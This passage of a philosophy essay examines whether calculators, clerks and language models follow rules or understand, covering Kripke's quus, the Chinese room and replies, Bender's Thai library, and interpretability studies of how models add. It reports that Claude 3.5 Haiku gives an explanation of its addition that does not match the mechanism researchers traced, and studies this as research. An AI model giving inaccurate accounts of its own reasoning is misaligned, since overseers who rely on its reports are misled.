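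Floyd returned to calculation in *“Surveyability” in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing* (2023). She draws on Wittgenstein's observation that mathematicians rarely quarrel for long over a result. A person may check a multiplication twice, or ask someone else to check it, but it would be odd to ask twenty people. If the checking never stopped, we would not call the activity calculation. Societies work hard to train people to apply such rules "unthinkingly", so that it does not matter who does the sum.

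This makes it harder to use Wittgenstein against the parity argument. Shanker and Floyd both tie calculating to shared human practices. But if Floyd is right, those practices include people making themselves as interchangeable as machines, and a clerk who stopped to justify every step would be doing the job badly.

### Why 68 + 57 is 125

Shanker assumes that the person, at least, has a rule that settles what she ought to write. Saul Kripke questioned this assumption in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Each of us has added only finitely many pairs of numbers, so there are numbers larger than any we have added. To keep the figures small, Kripke supposed that someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125.

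A sceptic asks how she knows that this is what she used to mean by "plus". Perhaps she meant a different operation, which Kripke called "quus":

- If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y is the same as x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y is 5.

Every sum she has done fits both operations. She once worked out that 12 plus 7 is 19, and 12 quus 7 is also 19. But 68 quus 57 is 5. If she used to mean quus, she should now answer 5 to go on in the same way.

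The suggestion is absurd, but Kripke wanted to know what fact about her makes it false. She may say she was following the method she learned at school, which includes carrying the one. The sceptic will ask how she knows that "carry" did not have an equally strange meaning, with an exception for large numbers. The sceptic can ask the same question about any instruction she cites to explain "carry".

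She could say instead that she was always disposed to answer 125, and would have done so if anyone had asked her last year. Kripke gave two reasons why this is not enough. Some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, so she has no disposition to give their sum, although it still has a right answer. She may also be disposed to make mistakes. A pupil who always forgets to carry will answer 115, but that does not make 115 the right answer. We therefore can't work out what the rule requires her to say just from what she is disposed to say.

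Many philosophers deny that Wittgenstein held this sceptical view. Proudfoot and Copeland think it highly questionable that he showed the meaning of language is never settled. On their reading, he thought following a rule is puzzling only if we assume that the person must have an interpretation of the rule in mind. He thought we can also grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that we show this grasp in what we do from case to case. This may remove the puzzle about the woman who answers 125, but it does so by appealing to what she and other people ordinarily do.

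### A calculator that shows 5

Suppose a calculator shows 5 when someone enters 68 + 57. Its owner will say it is broken. Yet every part has obeyed the laws of physics, and if we treat the sum as an experiment, 5 is simply the outcome.

A machine that shows 5 instead of 125 may have a worn contact. The designer may have made a mistake, in which case the machine is working as designed. Or somebody may have built it to compute quus, in which case it would be faulty if it showed 125. The circuits could be the same in the last two cases, so a physicist who knew everything about them could predict the 5 but could not tell from the circuits alone whether it was an error.

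Kripke drew much the same conclusion. He said that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on the program its designer had in mind, not on the machine as a physical object. In 1950 Turing had distinguished two kinds of machine error, and we have to refer to people to identify either one. In an error of functioning, a fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion is possible only when someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output, as when it prints a false equation.

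What counts as an error in an ordinary calculator depends on the practice of the people who buy and use it, even if its designer intended something else. If a manufacturer secretly meant its calculators to compute quus but sold them to the public for adding up bills, customers would still be entitled to a refund.

So Shanker seems right that a mechanism considered by itself has no standard of correctness. But we can also ask who decides that the woman has made a mistake if she answers 5. Kripke answered that other people do. Teachers and shopkeepers accept that a child has learned to add once her answers agree with theirs often enough. If she then says that 68 and 57 make 5, they say she has slipped, and if she goes on like this, they say she doesn't know what "plus" means. Kripke thought that nothing about a person considered in isolation makes it true that she means addition.

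This would put the person and the calculator in the same position. Users' practice fixes the calculator's rule and the community's practice fixes the person's, so it would be unfair to treat only the calculator's standard as coming from outside. Neither a full description of her nerve cells nor one of the calculator's circuits would help decide whether 5 was a mistake.

One objection is that 68 and 57 would make 125 even if everybody said 5. Wittgenstein can accept this, because in the passages Lupacchini discusses he treats agreement in how people act, not in their opinions, as a precondition for calculating. Unless people mostly reached the same results, there would be no such thing as adding. It does not follow that the answer to a sum is whatever the majority says, so a whole class that forgets to carry still gets the sum wrong.

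A more serious difficulty is that the person, unlike the calculator, belongs to the community. When the woman wrongly answers 5, other people tell her and she does the sum again, but when the calculator shows 5, they repair it or throw it away. She can also correct other people, including the teacher who taught her to add, while the calculator never judges anyone's sums or its own.

### A drilled pupil and a trained machine

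The difference between the woman and the calculator is clear, but some pupils and machines are harder to classify. For example, a pupil who has learned column addition entirely by drill may write down the right digits without being able to say why he carries the one. If following a rule requires being able to explain it, he is merely behaving as the rule says.

That requirement seems too strict. Prony's workers could not have explained why their additions produced logarithms, but it would be strange to say they were not adding. Durt, in *From Calculus to Language Game*, separates rigid from creative rule-following and holds that only the creative kind requires understanding in a fuller sense. The drilled pupil follows his rules rigidly, but he can still give a simple reason, such as "the table says 5", and accept that he copied the wrong entry.

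Drill alone does not guarantee that someone will even keep behaving as a rule says. Wittgenstein described a pupil who learns to write the series of even numbers and does it correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When his teacher objects, he says he was going on in the same way. His earlier answers agreed with the rule, just as the woman's sums agreed with quus, but the teacher now doubts whether he had understood the rule.

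There is no definite moment at which a drilled pupil begins to follow the rule. Wittgenstein made this point about learning to read. A beginner sometimes says the right word by luck or from memory, and later he can read, but it makes no sense to ask which word was the first he really read. The change is in how he handles words generally. A pupil learning to add probably changes just as gradually, as he learns to notice and correct his mistakes.

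Machines, too, can be trained by correction. In 1948 Turing described "unorganised machines", networks of simple two-state units connected largely at random. Proudfoot and Copeland say he was probably the first to think of building a computing machine this way. Such a network does nothing useful at first. A trainer interferes with it, in imitation of education, until it does what he wants. Turing believed that an infant's cortex is a machine of this kind.

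Suppose engineers train a network to add, using only numbers below 57, and it then answers 5 to 68 + 57. No part of it is broken, and its behaviour fits every example they gave it. They will say that it has learned the wrong thing, just as they would say of the pupil who wrote 1,004. An ordinary calculator can't go wrong in this way. Lupacchini makes the related point that learning machines, like children, can learn from experience only if they can make mistakes.

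But being changed by a trainer differs from accepting a correction. A carpenter who planes a warped shelf flat also makes it meet a standard, and the shelf has learned nothing. When a teacher tells a pupil that he forgot to carry, the pupil may look back over the page and find the same slip in two other sums. He has used the correction as a reason and applied it to cases the teacher did not mention.

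Turing wrote of punishing and rewarding his child machine, and of schoolmates who might make fun of it. Proudfoot and Copeland suggest that a follower of Wittgenstein would say Turing had placed the machine in a make-believe, inside which it sounds natural to say that it thinks. This is a fair warning about words such as "punish" and "teach", but it has less force against something we can check, such as whether a machine finds its other mistakes after one is pointed out. A program can easily print "I forgot to carry" after every sum, and present-day language models often produce such admissions, so we should judge whether a machine is accepting a correction by whether its later sums improve.

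### What is left of the distinction

The distinction between fitting a rule and being guided by one is sound. But by that distinction, a computer with stored instructions is guided by rules, as a clerk is, while a planet only fits them. Shanker's claim that a mechanism by itself has no standard of correctness also seems true, but a brain by itself has none either, so this lack cannot distinguish a machine from a person.

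A critic of parity can still say that the clerk answers to the rule, because he accepts corrections, corrects others and gives reasons, if only simple ones. An ordinary pocket calculator does none of this, so if long division includes answering to its rules, a calculator doesn't do everything a person does when dividing. But this version of the distinction no longer separates all people from all machines, because pupils acquire the ability by degrees and the argument doesn't rule out a machine acquiring it too.

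Even against the calculator, the critic must still connect following a rule with thinking. A clerk may complete a whole page without anyone correcting him or asking him for a reason. His ability to answer if someone did would show that he was following the rules of addition, and that a wrong digit would have been his mistake. It would not show that he was thinking as he wrote the right ones, since Prony's workers could accept a correction too, and many people have doubted whether their additions took any thought.

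## Whether the symbols mean anything to whoever manipulates them

Searle denied that computers follow rules because he thought their symbols mean nothing to them. In his argument, a person carries out a computer's program. The argument therefore relies on parity between the person and the computer, but Searle uses that parity to argue against the machine.

### The man in the Chinese room

Searle (1980) wrote *Minds, Brains and Programs* in response to claims about programs that answered questions about short stories, which Roger Schank and his colleagues had developed. In one example, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned and leaves angrily without paying. Most people would say that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's programs could give similar answers because they held general information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called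 "strong AI" held that a computer running the right program has a mind, and that a computer running Schank's programs literally understood the stories.

To test the claim, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match Chinese symbols by their shapes and which symbols to hand back in response. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". They can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. They also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those equally well. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones.

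Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because in his thought experiment he has everything the program could give a computer and still doesn't understand the stories. He starts from the person, who can tell us whether he understands. This makes his starting point much harder to dispute than that of other arguments for a negative conclusion, which start from a judgment about the machine and extend it to the person.

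In *Arguing with the Chinese Room*, DeBellis objects that even if one system passes for a Chinese speaker without understanding Chinese, other such systems might understand it. That is correct, but Searle needs only one case, because he was attacking the claim that the right program guarantees understanding. DeBellis doubts that anyone in AI held a view that strong. But Searle quoted Allen Newell, a pioneer of the field, as holding that the essence of the mental is the operation of a physical symbol system, which comes close to that view.

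The man in the room is thinking, since he reads instructions, compares shapes and keeps track of where he is. Philips, in *Do Computers Have Syntax?*, finds this ironic, because if computers are like the man, that suggests they do some thinking too.

We can ask separately whether someone carrying out a procedure is thinking at all and whether he is thinking about what the symbols stand for. The man in the room is thinking about squiggles and English sentences, but not about hamburgers. The thought experiment therefore doesn't support the conclusion that neither he nor the computer thinks. At most, it shows that neither understands the stories just by running the program.

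The man thinks about shapes, but we can't infer that the computer does too. He understands the English rules, whereas the computer's circuits can carry out its instructions without anything in the computer understanding them. Philips argues that a computer doesn't even search for ones and zeros, since there are no such shapes inside it. When he types 5 + 7, electrical impulses set off other impulses until a pattern that looks to him like 12 appears on the screen. On this view, the man does a good deal that the computer doesn't, but he still learns no Chinese from the program.

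### Three premises about form and content

Ten years later, Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in steps:

1. Computer programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols by their form alone.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Form by itself neither amounts to content nor is enough to produce it.
4. So programs neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

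Searle thought that some machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. He left open whether people could build a thinking machine from other materials. He held that such a machine would have to reproduce whatever powers of the brain cause thought, and that running a program could not do this by itself.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. In *Could a machine think?*, published in the same magazine, Churchland and Churchland (1990) replied that premise 3 already carries "90 percent of the weight" of the conclusion. Classical AI research aimed to find out whether symbols that interact in the right way, with the right inputs and outputs, could produce thoughts, so assuming that they can't means assuming that the research will fail.

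Searle answered that premise 3 is a logical truth. The man in the room could decide that the symbols stand for chess moves, while a woman looking through the window could read them as stock market predictions. The symbols themselves don't determine whether they are Chinese sentences, chess moves or stock market predictions.

It would be very hard to make sense of thousands of exchanges by reading the symbols as chess, but easy by reading them as Chinese. This suggests that the symbols' form restricts their meaning more than Searle allowed. But even if only one reading fitted, that might show only how an outsider could best interpret the symbols, while Searle's question is whether they mean anything to whatever is running the program.

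### Whether the whole room understands

Many critics agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say that the whole system does, which includes him, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head, even outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

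*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) points out that the man's failure to understand doesn't imply that the system fails too. This is still true if he memorises the rules. He would then give the right answer if asked in Chinese whether the customer ate the hamburger, but would have no idea if asked in English what the story was about. A defender of the systems reply can say that the man's head now contains two systems, only one of which understands Chinese.

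Searle thought the two parts of him in this version were nothing alike. The part that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the other part knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that the only reason to credit the second part with understanding is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He also argued that if suitable inputs, outputs and a program were enough, we would have to say that his stomach understands things, because at some level of description it processes information too.

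The comparison with the stomach is weak because the memorised system gives sensible replies about restaurants to anyone who speaks Chinese, and nobody has found a way to interpret digestion as doing anything similar. But Searle was right that his critics had not explained what the system's understanding consists in. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) likewise objects that the systems reply does not locate the understanding or provide a way to measure it, so Searle can always answer that the understanding isn't real. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* therefore treats the room as posing the problem of how a system can understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols doesn't.

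### The luminous room

The Churchlands thought the Chinese room persuades people by exploiting their ignorance of how understanding arises. They illustrated this with a parallel argument that someone might have used in 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither amount to luminance nor are enough to produce it.
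4. So electricity and magnetism neither amount to light nor are enough to produce it.

To support the third premise, the critic imagines a man waving a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, the man is producing electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark. Maxwell could have replied, correctly, that the waves are there but the man is moving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about a million billion, for anyone to see them. People at the time might have laughed at this reply.

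The man in the Chinese room is slow too. If a program needed a billion steps to answer a question and he took one step a second, he would take more than thirty years to answer. We picture him with a rule book and a few squiggles and are sure that nothing there understands Chinese. The Churchlands' example gives us a reason to distrust this confidence when the process we are judging is much bigger than the one we pictured.

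Searle replied that the two cases differ, because physicists explain light by the physical effects of electromagnetic waves, while symbols as such have no physical effects beyond causing the next step in the program. A real computer has other effects, such as giving off heat, but supporters of strong AI say these are irrelevant. However, a running program also determines which physical events in the machine cause which others. Searle's reply overlooks that supporters of strong AI can say this organisation produces understanding, whatever the machine is made of.

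The Churchlands have not shown that manipulating symbols can produce understanding. Maxwell's theory explained why a slowly moving magnet gives no visible light, but nobody has a comparable theory of how many steps, organised in what way, would amount to understanding. The luminous room weakens the Chinese room's support for premise 3, but the premise could still be true.

Some critics argued that a computer would understand Chinese if it simulated the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by imagining a man who follows a program to open and close valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the brain. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the pattern of the firings, not the brain's power to produce thoughts.

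In 1990 Searle offered a similar example, the "Chinese gym", against artificial neural networks, in which many simple units work at once. A hall full of people who speak only English do the work of the units, and none of them understands Chinese. Churchland and Churchland answered that no neuron in their brains understands English either. They also calculated that copying a brain, with one person for each of its hundred billion neurons and a child to run along each connection, would take at least a hundred trillion people. They believed such a crowd would probably think. Searle regarded its size as irrelevant, because one man could do the same computations one after another.

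### Adding in unfamiliar numerals

Someone outside the room could ask in Chinese for the sum of 7,823 and 4,567. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* notes that a room able to pass for a Chinese speaker would have to answer such questions for any numbers. No list of ready-made answers could cover every case, so the rule book must contain a procedure for addition. The man can follow it with a table of shapes, like the clerk whose digits became squiggles, and hand back the symbols for 12,390.

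Many people who are sure that the man following the procedure doesn't understand the story about the hamburger would probably be more willing to say that he is adding. One reason is that we expect an answer about a hamburger to express a belief about a hamburger, whereas "adding" can describe a way of getting sums. Rapaport used the word in that sense when he said that someone who only presses a calculator's buttons is adding.

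The rules for arithmetic also reveal more about what their symbols mean. If the man studied his table, he might notice that combining one squiggle with any other leaves the other unchanged, and that the order of the two makes no difference. He could eventually guess that the first squiggle is zero and that the table is for addition. He could not work out in the same way that a symbol means "hamburger", however long he studied the shapes. A numeral's meaning depends largely on its relations to other numerals, which the rules contain.

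Even so, the pattern doesn't completely settle what he is doing. Suppose the people outside read each numeral as a power of two, so that 3 stands for 8, 4 for 16 and 7 for 128. When he combines 3 and 4 to get 7, they read it as 8 × 16 = 128, which is also correct. Whether he is adding or multiplying depends on how they use his work.

This creates a difficulty for Hauser's argument about Cal. If a person can add without knowing that his squiggles have anything to do with numbers, it is easier to accept that a calculator adds, but harder to accept that adding always involves thinking about numbers. Unlike Hauser, Searle held that an adding machine understands "exactly nothing".

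### Links between signs and things

Perhaps the man doesn't know what the Chinese symbols mean because he has no contact with the things they stand for. In the robot reply, critics put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can see and handle those things. Searle answered that this already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough, and that adding the robot wouldn't help anyway. Suppose the man sits inside the robot's head and shuffles symbols, unaware that some come from the camera and others move the arms. In Searle's lecture *Can Computers Think?*, the robot picks up a hamburger, which sends the symbol for "hamburger" into the room. The man still can't tell what the symbol means, because he sees only the symbol and doesn't know what caused it.

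This answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because his critics credited the robot with understanding, not the man in its head. He is right that they have conceded something, but some philosophers are happy to concede it.

Fred Dretske held that computers lack causal connections between signs and the things they signify. In Hauser's summary, the sight or sound of a dog can make a person think of the word "dog", and this connection helps give the word its meaning. A computer may store the sentence "dogs are animals" in code, but no dog has ever caused it to produce the symbol for dogs. Hauser preferred this objection to Searle's because other people can observe such connections. When Searle says that symbols mean nothing *to* the computer, he may only mean that the computer isn't conscious.

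Hauser nevertheless thought Dretske set too strict a requirement. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, and that colours are qualities sighted people see, related to vision as tones are to hearing, so "red" means something when she uses it. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, wrote books full of words for things she could neither see nor hear. If a word needs a direct sensory link to have meaning, many of those words meant little or nothing to her, which Hauser considered absurd.

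Rapaport replied that even Keller had some causal links, through touch. A blind speaker also learns about colours from people who see them. These examples show that a few direct links can support a large vocabulary, but they don't show that a vocabulary could have meaning without any. Hauser allowed that people may need links for some words before they can mean anything by the rest.

Hauser's argument from numerals goes further. Nobody can see or touch the number two, and it doesn't cause anything, so a causal link to it seems impossible. Dretske's best answer is that a person must be able to apply the numeral to pairs of things, as in counting. But Hauser pointed out that someone cut off from all her senses could still count her breaths, or the carries in a sum she was doing in her head. If that is enough, he thought, then so is his calculator's counting of key presses and repetitions of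 its own steps.

Rapaport denied that a pocket calculator can count key presses. He suggested that its buttons and display are the numerals, and that the internal states connected to them serve as the numbers. He admitted that those states are arguably just more numerals. Both proposals set a very low standard for meaning. The digits on a car's mileage counter change reliably as the wheels turn, but few people would say that the counter means anything by them. So causal links don't seem to be enough for meaning, even if they are necessary.

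### Haugeland's dilemma

Even if a machine's symbols have meanings, it is hard to see how those meanings could affect what the machine does. The philosopher John Haugeland presented this as a paradox about mechanical reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985).

Someone who reasons from "all clerks are tired" and "Smith is a clerk" to "Smith is tired" draws the conclusion because of what the sentences mean. If the meanings of symbols affect how a machine manipulates them, the machine seems not to be mechanical, because meanings don't exert forces on its parts. If the meanings have no effect, the machine seems not to be reasoning, because whether a step is reasonable depends on what the symbols mean.

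The man in the Chinese room heeds the meaning of the English rules but ignores the meaning of the Chinese symbols. Philips thinks that anyone who manipulates symbols by rules must grasp some meanings, if only those of the instructions. But we can't explain a machine this way, because if we imagined a small reader inside it who understood its instructions, we would have to explain how that reader heeded meanings.

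Designers usually avoid the dilemma by writing rules that mention only the form of the symbols but always give results that make sense. The clerk, for example, can follow each rule for column addition without considering what the digits mean, and the result is still the correct sum. A sceptic can say that the reasoning then belongs to whoever designed the rules, which is Lovelace's objection again.

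The sceptic also has to explain how people reason, since no single nerve cell responds to meanings either. If a process can't be reasoning when its smallest steps don't depend on meaning, then people don't reason. Searle would answer that brains have causal powers that programs lack, but he would then be giving up the idea that a machine can't reason because its individual steps don't depend on meaning.

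### The library of Thai books

The linguist Emily Bender devised a similar thought experiment about language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text. As Gómez-Rodríguez (2025) describes it in *Grandes modelos de lenguaje*, a person who knows no Thai, not even the alphabet, is locked in a library full of Thai books. With unlimited time, she might find enough patterns to reply convincingly to Thai sentences. But Bender argues that she would never work out what the words mean, because she couldn't connect them to anything in the world. This is plausible only if the library has no picture books and no dictionaries that translate Thai into a language she knows.

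Harnad made much the same point in 1990 when he compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Bender and Alexander Koller also imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable, learns the patterns in two people's messages and eventually impersonates one of them. Bender (2025) explains in her lecture slides that a language pairs forms with meanings, while a language model trained to predict text receives only forms. She adds that children learn language through social contact.

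*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) treats the octopus and the library as new versions of the Chinese room. But Searle's man receives finished rules, while the prisoner has to discover the patterns herself, which makes her position closer to that of a language model during training.

If she studies the books as a person would, she isn't following the model's training procedure, so her failure to learn Thai doesn't show that the model must fail too. If she carries out the training calculations by hand, she takes the same steps as the computer. But then she is in the same situation as Searle in the Chinese room, and a critic can say that the system she has built on paper understands Thai even though she doesn't.

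Others think text alone is a richer source of meaning than this. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that a language model could in principle master language much as people do, though it can't by itself act on instructions in the world. Gómez-Rodríguez cites an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, such as "C3" and "D4", from the board game Othello. They didn't give it the rules or tell it there was a board. It learned to suggest legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, and it developed an internal representation of the board's 64 squares. When the researchers altered this representation, the model's play changed.

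The experiment is good evidence that a system can learn from symbols alone how something outside the text is organised. But Othello is more like arithmetic than like hamburgers, because what matters about a square is mostly how it relates to other squares and to the moves. Gómez-Rodríguez calls it a toy example compared with human language, and he thinks neither side has conclusive evidence.

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) partly supports both. According to the paper, a remarkable amount about form, and even about meaning, can be learned from statistics about text. But the paper also proves that systems trained on forms without their context learn an impoverished version of what speakers intend to say. It adds that the most capable language models no longer train on text alone, so the library doesn't describe their situation.

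Captioned photographs would help the prisoner, because she has already seen dogs and could recognise one in a picture. A model receives a picture as rows of numbers, which Searle would regard as more symbols it can't interpret. On Dretske's view the picture could make a difference, because a real dog in front of the camera helped cause those numbers.

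## Whether simple steps rule out understanding in a language model

### What a language model computes

Text, like pictures, reaches a language model as numbers. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common program splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into 359, 71 and 66291. These numbers are only labels, like the numbers on lockers.

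The model then replaces each label with a long row of numbers. Layer by layer, it multiplies these rows by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a few other fixed operations. Some of these steps, known as attention, mix information from earlier tokens into each token's row. For example, the row for "bat" may at first fit both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose its connection with animals if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

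After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the results would be about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program then picks the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

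A clerk could do all this with pencil and paper, using a table of random digits for the draws, without knowing what any token meant. In practice he could not finish, because even a fairly small model like Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights, and at one multiplication a second he would need over two centuries for each token.

Programmers wrote the arithmetic but did not choose the weights, which start as random numbers. A training program gives the model a passage of text and checks the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. In the example with three candidates, it is 0.41 if the first was right and 1.41 if the second was. The training program works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the penalty, adjusts each one a little in that direction, and repeats this over an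 enormous amount of text. Companies then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this later training changes the same weights and does not just add a filter on top.

### What this leaves of Lovelace's objection

Samuel chose the factors that his draughts program considered, but nobody decided what the weights of a language model should represent. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an article by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that such models "aren't programmed directly by humans" and that the strategies they learn "arrive inscrutable to us". Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Engineers can now get a machine to do things they do not know how to order it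 to do, because they only need to specify how it is trained.

Of the four senses of "told", determining the behaviour fits best, apart from the random draws. The engineers foresaw little of that behaviour. They specified steps such as multiplications, but none such as carrying the one.

A defender of Lovelace can say that the people who wrote the training text did the thinking. This is plausible when a model reproduces a famous proof, but less so when it uses a method that nobody wrote down. The defender can also point out that the user tells the model what to do. But a user who types "add 36 and 59" sets the task and leaves the method to the model, as an employer may with an experienced clerk.

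Training also helps explain why models decline some requests. People rate refusals of certain requests highly, and training adjusts the weights to make those refusals more likely, much as Turing intended reward signals to work in his child machine.

So such a machine now does some things that people do not know how to order it to do. This does not show that the machine thinks, since a river also follows a route to the sea that nobody planned, and it does so without thinking.

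### How one model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a method of this unplanned kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which are active only when one recognisable thing is present, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which others as the model worked on a problem, then tested their findings by suppressing or exchanging features in the original model.

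Researchers found that a language model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95.

The clerk who adds by shape also looks up 6 and 9 and finds a 5, but he needs a stroke to know that the answer is 95 and not 85. The model uses its rough estimate of 92 instead, since 95 is only 3 away from it and 85 is 7 away. This works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

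When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method, saying "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1" and then added the tens. They traced the sum again within this longer conversation and found the same two paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do sums as training adjusted its weights to give right answers.

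A test on a different task supports their account of the last-digit path. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model gave the year as 1998. The feature therefore affects the last digit even when the text contains no explicit sum.

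The researchers could still have missed a carrying step somewhere. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those it captures a small fraction of what happens in the model.

### People who misreport their own reasons

People also give wrong accounts of how they reached a result. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) collected many examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their own studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied it.

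Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to fix a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier set a cord swinging by brushing against it as if by accident, and most of them soon found the answer. Few mentioned the hint. One psychology professor said instead that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

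Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the processes behind their own judgements. When asked for reasons, they give ones that would plausibly lead someone to such a judgement, which is why outsiders who guess at the reasons tend to give the same ones. Lindsey and colleagues suggest something similar about the model, whose explanation of its own addition describes how people usually add.

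The model's false explanation does not show that it understands nothing about addition. Maier's professor also misreported how he got his answer, and few people would say he was not thinking when he solved the problem.

The comparison has limits. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people can report quite accurately on what they are attending to as they work. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by carrying the one usually knows that she did so, and it would be very odd if she had done something else entirely. Models may not always be wrong about themselves either. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and checked whether the model's reports about itself reflected the change. Sometimes they did, but very unreliably.

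### Later work on how models add

Later studies support the finding that models add by parallel partial methods, but they have not settled what happens to the carry.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. They had expected it to count round a circle of twelve months. A group of 28 artificial neurons in one layer does this addition, and also adds ordinary numbers, weekdays and hours.

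The neurons work somewhat like a set of dials, each of which returns to zero after a different number of steps, such as 2, 5, 10 or 20. For a sum of 14, the five-step dial points to 4, as it would for 9 or 19, but the other dials rule those out. Here too, several incomplete results together identify the answer. To check this, the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem. In more than 60 per cent of such transfers from questions about months, the model gave the expected sum, in this case 14 (or sometimes 114). The researchers did not ask the model to explain itself in this experiment, so the result has no bearing on the false explanation.

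Other researchers think models do track carries somehow. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and suggests that some other mechanism handles the carry between them. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) assumes that models usually add the digits within a column correctly, so it treats a digit that is one too low as a missed carry and a digit that is one too high as a carry added by mistake.

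In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested this more directly on Olmo-3-7B, a model with published versions from several stages of its training. He could tell from the model's internal numbers whether a column had a carry. He then tried to change the carry in 64 pairs of problems, chosen so that only one digit of the answer should change. One technique gave the expected answer in 12.5 per cent of cases with the fully trained version, and another never did.

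Olmo therefore contains information about carries, but Dalton could not show that the model uses it. Similarly, the sound of a typewriter may reveal which key the typist struck without helping to print the letter. Dalton acknowledges that he may have failed because he intervened in the wrong place. Lindsey and colleagues present evidence that a large model uses a definite method, which Dalton describes as suggestive but not definitive.

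Dalton also studied reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers. When he blocked the fully trained model's access to its own statements about carries, its later predictions changed more than when he blocked access to statements chosen at random. Less-trained versions also got more sums right when they were given the fully trained version's working. Like the notes that Turing's clerk leaves himself between sittings, the written steps seem to help produce the answer, while an explanation that a model gives afterwards cannot affect it.

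Claude's two paths are not the steps of column addition, so the parity argument does not extend a verdict on the clerk to Claude. A model that writes down each column and carry, and uses what it has written, follows steps much closer to the clerk's.

### "It only predicts words"

Many people reject the comparison before it gets that far. They say that a language model only predicts words, so it understands nothing. Fully stated, the argument might run:

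1. All a language model does is produce one token after another by simple arithmetical steps.
2. None of these steps involves any understanding.
3. If none of the steps in a process involves understanding, the whole process involves none.
4. So a language model understands nothing.

The first premise is true if it describes only the arithmetic and its output. Training a model to predict text does not imply that it learns only which words tend to follow others, though people often read the premise that way. Keller and Eisenmann compare the training goal with evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territories and form friendships. The best way to predict what follows "36 + 59 =" in a wide range of texts is to be able to add.

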